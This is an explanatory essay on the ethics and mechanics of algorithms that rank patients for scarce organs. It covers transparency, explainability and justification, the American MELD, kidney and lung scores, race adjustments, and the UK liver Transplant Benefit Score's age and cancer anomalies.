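# Transparency, explainability and justification in algorithmic medical allocation

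## What is a medical allocation algorithm, and what can be asked of it?

A medical allocation algorithm is a fixed procedure that ranks patients for a treatment too scarce to reach everyone who needs it. Hospital staff can apply one by hand with a printed chart, or a computer can apply it to a national waiting list. Organs from deceased donors are the standard example, but intensive care beds, ventilators and vaccines can also run short in an epidemic. The shortage of organs is severe. Lebret (2023) reports in *Allocating organs through algorithms and equitable access to transplantation* that almost 60,000 patients were active on organ waiting lists in the European Union in 2020.

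Committees rationed treatment long before they had formulas for it. In 1960s Seattle, they decided who would get one of the few dialysis machines by considering a patient's dependants and "social worth" along with the medical outlook. Critics attacked the policy for favouring parents and churchgoers. Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel (2009) recount the episode in *Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* and warn against expecting a formula to remove value judgements: "There are no value-free medical criteria for allocation." Medical facts determine how long a patient will probably live after a transplant, but whoever writes the procedure has to make a value judgement about whether a long expected survival should move that patient up the list.

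### The parts of an algorithm

Most allocation algorithms have the same few parts. The target is the quantity the algorithm predicts or maximises, such as five-year survival. The inputs are facts such as blood group, test results, age and distance from the donor hospital, and weights set how much each input counts. Cut-offs determine who may join the list or which class a patient falls into, and a tie-break separates patients with equal scores. The last part is doctors' discretion to override the result.

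Weights and cut-offs can have effects that their designers don't realise, as the former American rules for lungs show. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which makes organ allocation policy in the United States, used to sort lung candidates into classes that put geographic zone ahead of medical urgency, so a patient in a nearer zone stayed ahead of one further out, however ill the second patient became. The classes had no explicit weights, so analysts inferred them from the order in which the rules placed patients. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* reports that distance carried 81% of the total weight, urgency on the waiting list 7%, and survival after the transplant 3%.

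The network planned to replace the classes with a points system. A rating scale turns each fact about a patient into points (all or nothing for being a child, an S-shaped curve for distance), and the weighted points add up to one score. People have to choose the weights, and two groups that knew the field well chose differently. In a 2020 exercise, members of the transplant community gave survival after transplant 19.4% of the weight, while the network's lung committee gave it 9.9% in its first attempt.

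Tie-breaks matter because many patients on a list barely differ. In *Allocating limited health care resources*, the American Medical Association calls for an objective, flexible and transparent mechanism for such cases. Persad and colleagues accept a lottery between roughly equal candidates, because it stops a small difference from deciding who lives. Doctors can often override the computer's ranking. In the British liver scheme, according to the patient charity British Liver Trust, the highest scorer gets the organ only if the doctors judge it suitable.

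Algorithms also differ in where their weights come from. In a hand-written rule, people set every step and weight. In a fitted statistical formula, people choose the inputs and the form of the equation, and a computer calculates the weights that best match the records of past patients. In a machine-learning model, such as a neural network, the computer also works out much of how the inputs combine. Lebret notes that European organ exchanges have long used algorithms built on criteria of compatibility and priority, while researchers are developing machine-learning models to predict outcomes such as survival on the waiting list or graft rejection. These types can easily be combined. For example, a hand-written rule may rank patients by a score that comes from a fitted formula.

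Whether people can follow an algorithm often does not depend on whether it was written by hand or machine-learned. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018) describes a machine-learning model that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again. It consists of three if-then rules about age and past crimes, which anyone could apply in their head. Such a model is interpretable, meaning that it is simple enough for a person to follow its computation directly. Rudin adds that no single definition of interpretability suits every field, since a short list of variables helps in some and not in others. The opposite is a black box, a model whose computation people cannot follow. On Rudin's definition, a model is a black box if it is too complicated for any human to comprehend or if its owner keeps it secret, so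 even a simple points table is a black box if a company does not disclose it.

### What allocation is for

The British Liver Trust describes three goals that the British health service considered when it designed its scheme for allocating livers. Allocating by need puts the sickest patient first, so that as few people as possible die waiting. Allocating by utility gives the liver to whoever will live longest after the operation. Allocating by benefit gives it to whoever will gain the most extra life from the transplant, which requires comparing each patient's forecast survival with and without the operation.

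"Utility" has two meanings here. The charity uses it to mean all the years a patient lives after the transplant, including those the patient would have lived without it. OPTN uses it to mean maximising the net benefit to the community, which is closer to what the British scheme calls benefit. From here on, "utility" has the narrower British meaning.

Two more aims have little to do with how much benefit the organ produces. One is to give each patient an equal chance of getting the liver, because each has a life to lose. A lottery does this directly. *Emergency department triage* suggests that a system built on equality would presumably treat patients first come, first served, but Persad and colleagues reject queues because people with money, information and fast transport get to the front.

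The other aim is to give priority to the worse off. This can mean the patients who are worst off now because they are closest to death, which is again a criterion of need, or those who are worst off over a whole life because they have had the fewest years, which favours the young.

### One liver, three patients

Suppose a single liver becomes available and three patients could use it. Doctors have estimated how many more years each patient can expect to live, on average, with and without a transplant. The figures are invented.

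| Patient | Years without | Years with | Gain | Rule that puts the patient first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 4 | 3.5 | Need |
| B | 6 | 15 | 9 | Utility |
| C | 2 | 12 | 10 | Benefit |

All three rules are short enough to print on a card and use the same forecasts, but each selects a different person. Missing facts do not explain the difference, because the rules would select different people even if the forecasts were perfect.

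One formula can reproduce all of these results. It gives each patient a score equal to the years expected with a transplant minus *k* times the years expected without one, where somebody must choose the weight *k*. The formula is the utility rule when *k* is 0 and the benefit rule when *k* is 1. When *k* is large enough, the years expected without a transplant determine the ranking, which then matches the need rule. For these patients, B comes first when *k* is below 0.75, C when it is between 0.75 and about 5.3, and A when it is higher. A computer could find the best *k* for a stated goal, such as the fewest deaths on the waiting list, but it could not choose the goal from the survival data alone.

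Each choice can be defended, but each also gives some patient grounds to object. A will die in about six months. Many people feel that imminent death is itself a reason for priority, and some official guidance reflects this view. *Systemising triage*, a comparison of COVID-19 guidelines, found that the Swedish one put the most seriously ill first, while most others leaned towards saving the most lives. Persad and colleagues think putting the sickest first is a mistake when the shortage is permanent. C has two years left now but will later be as sick as A is today, and livers will be just as scarce. They argue that choosing A for being sickest *today* relies on a morally arbitrary fact about timing.

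The argument for B is that the liver would be used for 15 years. But B can expect to live six of those years without it, so the benefit rule favours C. C's expected gain is only one year larger than B's, however, and the British Liver Trust concedes that survival with and without a transplant is hard to forecast accurately. If C's expected survival after the operation were 10.9 years instead of 12, B would have the larger gain. Someone who takes this uncertainty seriously might treat B and C as tied and draw lots.

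A lottery among all three would give each patient a one-in-three chance. The average gain would be 7.5 years per liver, compared with 10 under the benefit rule. How serious that loss of 2.5 expected years is depends on how much weight one gives to A having had a chance.

Giving priority to whoever is worst off over a whole life also requires knowing the patients' ages. Suppose A is 68, B is 30 and C is 50. Without a transplant, B would die at about 36, far younger than A or C, so B is the worst off by this measure despite being the healthiest of the three today. Persad and colleagues would give such a young adult extra priority, but would balance it against prognosis and other considerations. OPTN, the American network, instead holds in *General Considerations in Assessment for Transplant Candidacy* that age itself should not restrict transplantation, though it accepts that longer life expectancy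 supports a stronger claim on grounds of utility.

Asking the public does not identify a single best principle either. Cookson and Dolan's *Principles of justice in health care rationing* draws on a study in which small groups discussed a choice among four patients. Participants seemed to support a mixture of need, maximising and egalitarian principles.

### Three things a patient may ask

Suppose the hospital adopts the benefit rule and C gets the liver. B asks why, which could be any of three requests.

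B may be asking to see the rule. This is a request for transparency, the public availability of the facts about a system: its purpose, inputs, rules, data and results. The hospital can meet this request by publishing a document, even if B doesn't understand it. *Black box medicine and transparency* (Ordish, Brigden and Hall, 2020) follows the philosopher Onora O'Neill in treating transparency as disclosure, which need not communicate anything to anyone, so a thousand pages of published code would count.

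Or B may be asking how the rule produced this particular result. Explainability means that a person can be told, in terms they can follow, how an algorithm produced a given output. Here the explanation is easy: "You stood to gain nine years and C stood to gain ten. Had your outlook without a transplant been under five years, you would have come first." Ordish and colleagues stress that a good explanation depends on what the listener wants explained and why. B's surgeon might want to know whether a faulty blood test lowered the score. An auditor would care more about whether the formula treats other patients like B the same way.

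If a black box such as a neural network had produced the forecasts, the hospital could still show B the subtraction, because the ranking rule applied to the forecasts is simple. But the hospital could not say why the network forecast six years for B rather than four without a post hoc explanation, which is an account of the output that a second method produces afterwards.

But B may accept every number and still object: "I would have lived 15 years with that liver, and C will live 12. Why is that right?" Repeating the arithmetic will not answer this. The hospital has to argue that a transplant should be credited only with the years of life it adds, and that adding years matters more than rescuing the person nearest to death, which A may well dispute. B is asking about justifiability, which is whether there are good moral reasons for a decision or for the pattern of benefits and harms it produces.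 Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, use the term a little more narrowly, to mean an algorithm's ability to provide understanding of why its decision is correct. They contrast it with transparency, the openness of the algorithm's inner workings to human scrutiny, and argue that justifiability better serves the purposes for which people usually demand transparency.

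One of those purposes is procedural fairness, which concerns how a decision is reached rather than its result. Muralidharan and Savulescu describe it as treating relevantly similar cases alike. All three rules do this, since each would treat two patients with identical forecasts the same way. In slides on transplant ethics, the ethicist James Childress separates the formal criterion of justice (treat similar cases similarly) from material criteria, such as urgency, which identify the similarities that matter. The choice between A, B and C is entirely about material criteria, so consistency cannot settle it.

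The WHO's 2010 principles on transplantation call for allocation rules that are "equitable, externally justified, and transparent", and the Council of Europe's *Human Rights and Biomedicine (Additional Protocol)* (2002) requires "transparent, objective and duly justified rules". Neither phrase specifies which patient a hospital should choose. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (2002) states, within a page, that allocation should maximise the benefit of transplantation and that the most important factor is to maximise equality of opportunity. When three patients need one liver, these two aims can favour different patients.

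### The four principles, and machine ethics

Doctors who face a moral problem usually apply four principles, an approach called principlism. The principles are respect for autonomy (a patient's right to make their own decisions), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (doing no harm) and justice. Of these, autonomy most clearly supports openness. The AMA's *Transparency in Health Care* (2022) starts from autonomy and concludes that physicians must tell patients about guidelines and other tools that influence their care. Autonomy also gives B the right to refuse a liver, but not the right to receive one.

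The other principles are of limited help. Under beneficence, the doctors of A, B and C should each seek the liver for their own patient. Whoever receives it, withholding it from the others causes harm. That leaves justice, where the disagreement began. *Ethical triage during the COVID-19 pandemic* similarly argues that the four principles may not provide enough guidance in emergencies, and that doctors must add other criteria for sharing out scarce resources.

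Machine ethics is the field that tries to make machines act on ethical principles. In an ordinary allocation algorithm, people settle the moral question beforehand and the computer only applies their answer. A machine-ethics system would do part of the moral weighing itself, so its designers would have to state principles like these precisely enough for a computer to apply them to A, B and C.

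## How do the scores now in use rank patients?

The United States is a good place to study these scores because OPTN publishes its formulas in full. About 100,000 people are on the American transplant list at any time, most of them waiting for a kidney, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works* (2026). When an organ becomes available, the organisation that recovers it enters the donor's details into a national computer system, which ranks the possible recipients. If the first patient's hospital declines the offer, it moves to the next patient. Hospitals differ widely in which organs they accept. One large study found about a 16-fold variation between centres in how quickly patients get a kidney transplant. A high score brings an early offer, but whether the patient gets the organ also depends on what the hospital is willing to accept.

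### Livers

The American liver score ranks by need. Patients aged 12 and over get a MELD score (Model for End-Stage Liver Disease), which runs from 6 to 40 and reflects the risk of dying soon without a transplant. Unlike the British liver score, it ignores how long the patient would live afterwards. Dale, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Inconsistent values and algorithmic fairness*, a review of American organ scores, give the formula for the current version, MELD 3.0, which the network adopted in 2023:

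MELD 3.0 = 6 + 1.33 (if female) + 4.56 ln(bilirubin) + 0.82 (137 − sodium) − 0.24 (137 − sodium) ln(bilirubin) + 9.09 ln(INR) + 11.14 ln(creatinine) + 1.85 (3.5 − albumin) − 1.83 (3.5 − albumin) ln(creatinine)

Bilirubin is a waste product that a failing liver stops clearing, INR measures how slowly the blood clots, and creatinine rises as the kidneys fail. Low sodium and low albumin (a blood protein) are also signs of advanced disease. Because of the logarithms (ln), points depend on proportional changes, so a rise in INR from 1 to 2 adds as many points as a rise from 2 to 4.

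The 1.33 points for women are new in this version. Muscles produce creatinine, and women on average have less muscle, so the same degree of kidney failure gives a woman a lower reading. An invented female patient with a bilirubin of 3, sodium of 132, INR of 1.5, albumin of 3 and creatinine of 1.0 would have a rounded score of 18 without the extra points. A man whose kidneys work equally badly might have a creatinine of 1.2, and if his other results were the same, he would score 20. The 1.33 points raise her score to 20 as well.

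The change made forecasts of death within 90 days slightly more accurate, raising the c-statistic, the usual measure, from 0.862 to 0.869. The c-statistic is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who dies than to one who survives, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Early studies suggested that the new score would also prevent at least 20 deaths a year on the waiting list. OPTN reported in March 2025 that women's transplant rate had risen more than men's in the first year.

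Dale and colleagues still doubt that a forecast of death is the right place to correct an inequality. The extra points belong in the forecast if women with these blood results die more often than men with the same results. But if the points compensate women for having lost out under earlier scores, they are a fairness policy and shouldn't be judged by predictive accuracy. The review recommends keeping fairness adjustments out of the prediction and making them elsewhere in the allocation rules.

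Some patients, such as those with liver cancer, are sicker than their blood tests suggest. Their hospitals can request a higher score from the National Liver Review Board, a pool of transplant doctors described in OPTN's *Further Enhancements to the National Liver Review Board*. If the board refuses, nine randomly selected members can hear an appeal. The added points, called exception points, may overcorrect. Dale and colleagues cite research in which liver cancer patients with exception points did better after transplant than patients without exception points.

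### Kidneys

Dialysis can keep many kidney patients alive for years, so urgency matters less in allocating kidneys. The main rules use two scores to match the kidneys expected to last longest with the patients expected to live longest.

The Kidney Donor Risk Index estimates how likely a donated kidney is to fail, using facts about the donor such as age, height, blood pressure history and cause of death. The Kidney Donor Profile Index (KDPI) converts that estimate into a percentile, with lower numbers for kidneys less likely to fail.

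The second, Estimated Post-Transplant Survival (EPTS), measures the patient, and again a low number is better. It uses only age, diabetes, time on dialysis and any previous organ transplant. For a patient over 25 who is on dialysis and doesn't have diabetes, the raw score is:

0.047 × (age − 25) + 0.315 × ln(years on dialysis + 1) + 0.398 (if the patient has had a transplant before)

A 35-year-old who has spent two years on dialysis and never had a transplant scores 0.82, and a 60-year-old with the same history scores 1.99. Diabetes adds 1.262 but reduces the effect of the other terms, so the 35-year-old would score 1.82 with diabetes, the same penalty as being 21 years older.

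The computer converts the raw scores to percentiles too. Patients in the best 20% get priority for kidneys in the best 20%. For most other kidneys, waiting time affects the order much more.

David Robinson's book *Voices in the Code* (2022) describes the decade of argument that led the network to this arrangement. In 2007 the kidney committee presented a proposal called "life years from transplant" at a public meeting in Dallas. It was a version of the benefit rule from the example of A, B and C, and would have produced more years of life overall by moving kidneys towards younger patients. Older patients would have waited longer, and people at the meeting objected. In 2011 the committee suggested matching most kidneys by age instead, giving priority to patients within 15 years of the donor's age. It dropped the idea after federal officials warned that this would break the law against age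 discrimination.

The board approved the final rules in 2013, and they took effect in December 2014. They kept longevity matching, but only for the top fifth of kidneys. The network also began counting waiting time from the day a patient started dialysis, even if a hospital had put them on the list years later. This helped patients, many of them Black, whose doctors had referred them late.

Participation therefore changed who gets a kidney, but the compromise gave up some of the extra years of life expected from the 2007 proposal. Robinson gives much of the credit to published simulations, which let people see how a proposal would affect patients like them before it became policy. But he also shows that the process was slow and that transplant professionals did more of the talking than patients did.

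### Lungs

The Composite Allocation Score, a points system that runs from 0 to 100, replaced the old lung classes. The network calls the approach continuous distribution, because no boundary puts one group of patients ahead of another. The score has five parts: urgency, survival after transplant, biological disadvantage (being hard to match), patient access (priority for children and past organ donors) and placement efficiency (the cost and difficulty of transport). Whether such different values belong on one scale is a moral question.

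OPTN's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score*, updated in May 2026, gives the current weights and calculates the score of a fictional 69-year-old patient as an example. It multiplies each rating by its weight to get the points.

| Factor | This patient | Rating | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 200 days' survival expected in the next year without a transplant | 13.69% | 23.6111 | 3.2324 |
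| Survival after transplant | 1,270 days expected in the first five years | 69.55% | 23.6111 | 16.4215 |
| Blood type | B | 44.76% | 4.7222 | 2.1138 |
| Antibodies | Rule out 51% of donors | 9.51% | 4.7222 | 0.4491 |
| Height | 195 cm | 18.23% | 4.7222 | 0.8609 |
| Under 18 when listed | No | 0% | 18.8889 | 0 |
| Past living donor | Yes | 100% | 4.7222 | 4.7222 |
| Placement efficiency | 260 nautical miles from the donor | 85.93% | 15.0000 | 12.8895 |
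| **Total** | | | **99.9999** | **40.6894** |

The urgency rating comes from a curve, (25^(1 − days/365) − 1)/24. For 200 days, the exponent is 0.452 and 25 to that power is 4.28. Subtracting 1 and dividing by 24 gives 0.137, which earns 3.2 of the 23.6 points. The curve is steeper for patients with fewer days, so a patient with 20 days would get 19.6 points. The committee wanted to magnify differences among the patients closest to death, who may die before they get another offer.

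The weights alone do not show how much each factor matters. Urgency and survival after transplant have equal weights, but this patient gets five times as many points for survival. Having once donated an organ earns the patient more points than having 200 days to live. The patient gets 12.9 points for distance, but this hardly separates them from others nearby, because points fall only from 15 very close to the donor to 12.75 at 400 nautical miles. They fall by another nine between 400 and 1,000 nautical miles. Being under 18 when listed adds as many points as a fall in expected survival from 200 days to about seven would.

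The survival forecasts themselves come from fitted formulas. In the guide's example, the formula for a 51-year-old with emphysema adds up terms for age, oxygen use, blood tests and other factors. Each 100 feet that the patient can walk in six minutes, for example, subtracts 0.099. The total is 1.12, so the patient's risk of death is e^1.12, or about 3.06, times the baseline. The computer then adjusts the baseline probability of being alive on each of the next 365 days and adds up the adjusted probabilities to get an expected number of days. If a test result is missing, it uses a default, sometimes the value least favourable to the patient.

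These forecasts are not equally good. Dale and colleagues report a test of the previous lung score in which the c-statistic was 0.85 for survival on the waiting list but only 0.58, little better than chance, for survival after transplant. Nearly a quarter of the points in the new score depend on forecasting survival after transplant. The 0.58 may not apply exactly to the new score, because the old one forecast survival one year after the operation and the new one forecasts it five years after.

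### How the lung weights were chosen

The network began with the 2020 comparison exercise, in which participants judged which factor in each pair mattered more and by how much, and software turned their answers into weights. (Other researchers have tried to learn weights from surveys of the general public.) According to Valapour and colleagues (2022), several rounds of preference analysis led to weights of 15% for candidate biology and 20% for patient access. The lung committee wanted more evidence before it set the weights for urgency, survival and placement efficiency, so the researchers simulated different combinations to see how each would affect deaths and transplant centres.

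The plan then went out for public comment in August 2021. The board considered it that December, when OPTN (2021) set out the score's five components in a briefing paper. The score took effect in March 2023, with urgency, survival and patient access weighted at 25% each, biology at 15% and placement efficiency at 10%.

When proposals are simulated one at a time, a committee sees only the options it thought of. Papalexopoulos, Bertsimas and colleagues proposed an alternative in *Ethics-by-design* (2022). They use machine learning to predict the results of a great many possible policies, then optimisation to find the best achievable result on one goal for any given level of another. Policymakers, patients and doctors can explore these trade-offs before anyone commits to a set of weights.

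Suppose one set of weights leads to 100 deaths a year and an average journey of 200 miles, and another leads to 110 deaths and 220 miles. The second is worse on both measures, so nobody who cares only about these two goals has a reason to choose it. A third set, with 90 deaths and 350 miles, remains an option, and people have to decide whether saving ten more lives a year justifies the extra flights and cost. The method rules out sets like the second and shows the trade-offs between the rest, but its results are only as reliable as the simulation behind them.

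Simulations can fail to predict how a score will affect patients. After the lung score began, patients with blood type O unexpectedly received fewer transplants, according to Neeraj Sinha's comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*. They can accept lungs only from type O donors, while everyone else can accept type O lungs too. The old rules had protected type O patients by putting patients with the donor's exact blood type first. OPTN gave them more points in September 2023.

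Early results look good. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026) reports more transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. According to the trade magazine RT, one study found that the most urgent 5% of patients were three times less likely to die waiting than under the system used before 2017.

### The 2026 change, and the other organs

The weights in the table differ from the original ones because of a dispute about efficiency. Organ recovery organisations sometimes pass over patients on the ranked list, often to place an organ before it deteriorates. In October 2025 the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network, reported that this had become more common for lungs since the new score began. On 20 November the board voted 30 to 2 for an emergency increase in the weight of placement efficiency from 10%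 to 15%, with the other weights reduced in proportion. The 69-year-old now gets 27.8 points from the seven other factors, down from 29.4.

According to the meeting summary from OPTN (2025), all the members of the lung committee were uncomfortable with changing the system, partly because skipping was already falling towards its earlier level. But they also voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that 15% and a new distance curve would be the most responsible option if the board insisted on acting. Some opponents say that the committee unanimously rejected the change, which leaves out this vote. The committee's rushed modelling found that going above 15% was associated with more deaths on the waiting list, and that short patients remained especially sensitive to the change.

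The new weights took effect in May 2026, before the public comment period that normally comes first. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, and the main international society of heart and lung transplant specialists objected to this and to the lack of evidence. Two transplant doctors in Florida argued that hospitals can already filter out distant offers, so the score need not penalise patients whose hospitals are willing to travel. That seems a strong objection to using the score for this purpose, although filters alone might not stop organisations from skipping patients. The change will lapse after 12 months unless the board makes it permanent.

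The new weights were public, and the critics understood them. They asked what justified giving more weight to a shorter journey and less to a patient's condition.

Continuous distribution was supposed to spread to every organ. OPTN's project list shows papers on kidneys and pancreases as late as winter 2025, and on livers, intestines and hearts in summer 2024. In July 2025, HRSA announced in *Modernization in Action* that all new policy work on continuous distribution would pause until the network had dealt with skipping. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback Regarding Potential Implications of Analytic Choices for OPTN AOOS Datasets*, gave limited money and more urgent safety work as the main reasons. Before work resumes, HRSA wants a plan to reduce skipping in lung transplantation and another for monitoring the next organ. The pause was still in force in January 2026, and HRSA (2026) announced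 no restart in its August update. Lungs remain the only organ for which the network ranks patients this way.

### Unstated goals and weak reasons

Dale and colleagues reviewed 127 articles on the systems for allocating livers, kidneys, lungs and hearts. They found that the ethical standard changes from organ to organ, and that a single score may combine several conflicting goals without making clear which comes first. The liver score is meant to prevent deaths on the waiting list, the kidney scores favour long survival, and the lung score is meant to do both. Some of these differences are defensible, since a patient with liver failure has no equivalent of dialysis. But people can judge whether that reason explains the difference only if the network states it openly.

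The review also criticises how designers choose variables. Most are included because they are associated with survival in past records, which does not show that they cause survival or should affect who gets an organ. The review calls for a better argument for the 20% kidney cut-off too. Heart allocation has a different problem, because a patient's place in the six tiers depends partly on the treatment they are receiving. After the network introduced those tiers in 2018, doctors made much more use of the short-term heart pumps that bring a higher rank.

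The reviewers' clearest case is the use of race in the kidney donor index. The original index treated a kidney from a Black donor as about 20% more likely to fail than an otherwise identical one, which led hospitals to discard more of these kidneys. In a study of 66,987 transplants, removing race barely affected accuracy, lowering the c-statistic from 0.640 to 0.639. The network removed race from the index in late 2024.

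### The race term in kidney function

An older race adjustment delayed the point at which some Black patients started to accumulate waiting time for a kidney transplant. Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, age and sex, and the result is called the estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR). An adult who is not on dialysis starts to accumulate waiting time once the eGFR falls to 20. One widely used equation, published in 2009, multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black, which made the kidneys look healthier. If the other inputs gave 18, a white patient qualified, but a Black patient with the same inputs got 20.9 and had to wait until the unadjusted figure fell to about 17.3.

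The race term was not secret, but it lacked a good justification. The equation was in medical journals, and many laboratories printed two results, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Its defenders said that Black people have more muscle and therefore more creatinine, which is the same kind of argument that supports the 1.33 liver points for women. But the evidence for a difference in muscle between the sexes is far stronger, and race is a social category from which a doctor can infer little about a particular patient's muscle. The liver points also help a group that the score had disadvantaged, while the race term delayed treatment for a group that already waited longer.

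OPTN banned race-based estimates from 27 July 2022. In January 2023 it began requiring kidney programmes to find the Black patients on their lists whose start dates the old equations had delayed, and to apply to correct those dates. By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 patients had gained an average of two years of waiting time, according to the Associated Press.

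## Why do published rules rank patients in ways no one intended?

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant (NHSBT), the public body that runs organ allocation in Britain, began ranking most adults in the United Kingdom who need a liver on a single national list. Its *National Liver Offering Scheme* gives the aims as more years of life from donated livers and fewer deaths on the waiting list. Nobody at NHSBT set out to penalise patients for having cancer or being young, but patients with liver cancer rarely got a liver through the new ranking in its first three years, and younger adults often had to be much sicker than older ones to reach the top.

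### Two forecasts and a subtraction

Under the old system, livers went to hospitals by region, and doctors chose among their patients by need. They could measure need with UKELD, a formula that uses a few blood tests and gives sicker patients higher scores. In November 2013 a working group began to compare alternatives. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), its task was to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. A year later the group recommended ranking patients by benefit.

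In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how the score was developed. Statisticians fitted two models to the national transplant registry. The first predicts how long a patient will survive on the waiting list, and the second how long the patient will survive after a transplant. They then simulated what would have happened to a separate group of past patients under the need rule (the first prediction alone), the utility rule (the second alone) and the benefit rule (the difference between the two). The benefit rule performed best when deaths and years of life were considered together.

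Both models are regressions, fitted formulas that, like those behind the American lung score, adjust a baseline survival curve to get an expected number of days alive. The Transplant Benefit Score is then a subtraction:

score = expected days alive with this liver − expected days alive without a transplant

The computer counts only days within the next five years. (The British Liver Trust tells patients that the score compares their chances of being alive in five years, which is simpler but not quite the same.) The second forecast depends partly on the donor, so the computer recalculates every patient's score for each new liver.

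In *Does the UK’s liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues count 28 facts about the donor and recipient that the algorithm uses. NHSBT's 2025 policy lists 22, 16 about the recipient and six about the donor. Only patients within 20 kg of the donor's weight compete for a liver. If two patients' scores are equal to five decimal places, the one with the lower registration number ranks higher.

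Many livers never reach this ranking. Super-urgent patients are offered livers first, and local doctors choose the recipient when a donor has died because the heart stopped. A random draw sends about one in ten of the livers that reach the main adult lists to patients with "variant syndromes", such as unbearable itching, whom the computer ranks by waiting time. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* records that 2,389 of about 6,600 liver transplants from deceased donors in the scheme's first seven and a half years followed an offer based on the score.

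### What the five-year cap leaves out

The designers stopped counting at five years because their data covered only five years. Two hypothetical patients show the effect of this cutoff.

| Patient | Years without, first five | Years with, first five | Gain the score counts | Gain over a lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 30 | 3.0 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 30 |
| Aged 65 | 1.6 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 12 |

The 65-year-old ranks first, although the 30-year-old stands to gain 18 more years over a lifetime. The cap discards 95% of the younger patient's gain and 76% of the older patient's.

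Both patients have the same forecast with a transplant, and forecasts in the real scheme are also similar. About 85% of patients survive five years after the operation, so almost everyone's forecast is close to 4.5 years. Because this number hardly varies, the ranking depends mainly on what is subtracted from it, the forecast of survival without a transplant. Narayanan and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measures need, even though its supporters had presented forecasting survival after transplant as the main reason for replacing the old system.

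A ranking by need can disadvantage younger patients if it forecasts that they will survive longer without a transplant than equally ill older patients. In 2024 researchers tested this using synthetic data and the records of 1,808 patients assessed at the Scottish Liver Transplant Unit in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over and patients aged 25 to 49 were equally ill on the standard measures, with a median UKELD of 56 in both groups. But the score's first model predicted a median survival without a transplant of 263 days for the older group and 861 for the younger group. The forecasts for survival after a transplant were almost the same, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. The older group therefore had a median score of 1,317, against 706 for the younger group.

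Some older patients scored high enough for a likely offer even with a UKELD below 49, the minimum for joining the list, while many younger patients needed a UKELD above 60 to score as high. The American and Eurotransplant scores, which the researchers ran on the same patients, did not favour either age group.

If younger people really can wait three times as long with the same blood results, then older patients do have the greater need, and the objection is only to the cap. But the researchers warn that biases in the waiting-list data may have distorted the forecasts. For example, if doctors used to find livers quickly for the sickest young patients, the young people recorded as going without one would mostly be the healthier ones.

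A patient group predicted the cap's effect in 2015, three years before the scheme began, when it told the health service that stopping at five years "underestimates the gain in life years" for younger patients. But replacing the cap with a lifetime count would put the 30-year-old far ahead and invite the objections raised against the American kidney committee's 2007 proposal. It would also require forecasts that reach decades beyond the data.

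### Sarah Meredith's score

The age problem became widely known in November 2023, when the *Financial Times* reported the case of Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. Narayanan and colleagues retell her story. She found out by accident that the score existed and would determine whether she got a liver. Her liver doctors knew little about it. They could turn down an unsuitable liver on her behalf, but no doctor could override her score, and she had nowhere to appeal. When she asked the health service to explain the calculation, staff repeatedly told her that she wouldn't understand it.

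Meredith eventually found an online calculator built by a team under Ewen Harrison, a surgeon and data scientist who had studied the score. She could use it to see how strongly the score favoured older patients. Narayanan and colleagues take this as evidence that people don't need to know how an algorithm works internally to understand how it behaves, especially if they care about only one case. That seems right for Meredith's question about how her score came about, but she couldn't use the calculator to judge whether it was fair to stop counting at five years.

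Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. The Edinburgh figures support a weaker claim, that many younger patients face a much higher bar but not an impossible one. Local doctors can also give younger patients livers that are not allocated by the score. But whether they do depends on where the patient is treated, and the national scheme was introduced partly to reduce such differences.

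### How cancer improved a forecast

The other fault affected patients with hepatocellular carcinoma, a cancer that often develops in an already damaged liver. Of two patients with the same blood results, the first model could predict that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. The score subtracts that forecast, so the tumour moved the patient down the list. *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme* (Attia, Rowe and Harrison, 2023) reported the problem in *The Lancet*.

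Narayanan and colleagues suggest an explanation. The score uses one set of formulas for patients with cancer and another for everyone else, each fitted to its own group. Surgeons may put cancer patients on the list because of the tumour, while their livers still work fairly well, so as a group they may survive longer on the list. Suppose that a patient with failing liver function has a forecast of 300 days under the formula for patients without cancer. A scan then finds a tumour, the computer switches formulas, and the forecast becomes 700 days. If the forecast after transplant stays at 1,600 days, the patient's score falls from 1,300 to 900 on the day of the bad news. (The figures are invented.)

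Doctors who defended the scheme replied in *The Lancet*. According to a reader's comment beneath Narayanan and colleagues' essay, one reply, by Raj and colleagues, argued that young people with cancer have more stable livers and do badly after an early transplant because the cancer comes back. This is a reason not to give every cancer patient top priority, but it doesn't explain why a tumour should lengthen the forecast for a patient whose blood results haven't changed.

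Another reply concerned the alternative, the exception points that cancer patients get in the American and Eurotransplant systems. *From prediction to practice* (Zarrinpar and Orinion, 2026) notes that these points have drawn the opposite complaint. But they are at least a visible adjustment that a committee can debate and reduce.

NHSBT updated the weights and baseline curves in October 2022 to correct the problem. In April 2025 patient groups were still asking whether the correction had worked.

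### The case for the score

Allen and colleagues found that deaths on the waiting list fell significantly in the scheme's first two years and that patients survived longer from the day they joined the list. Survival after transplant did not get worse, which had been a risk because a system that favours very sick patients can give livers to people too ill to do well with them.

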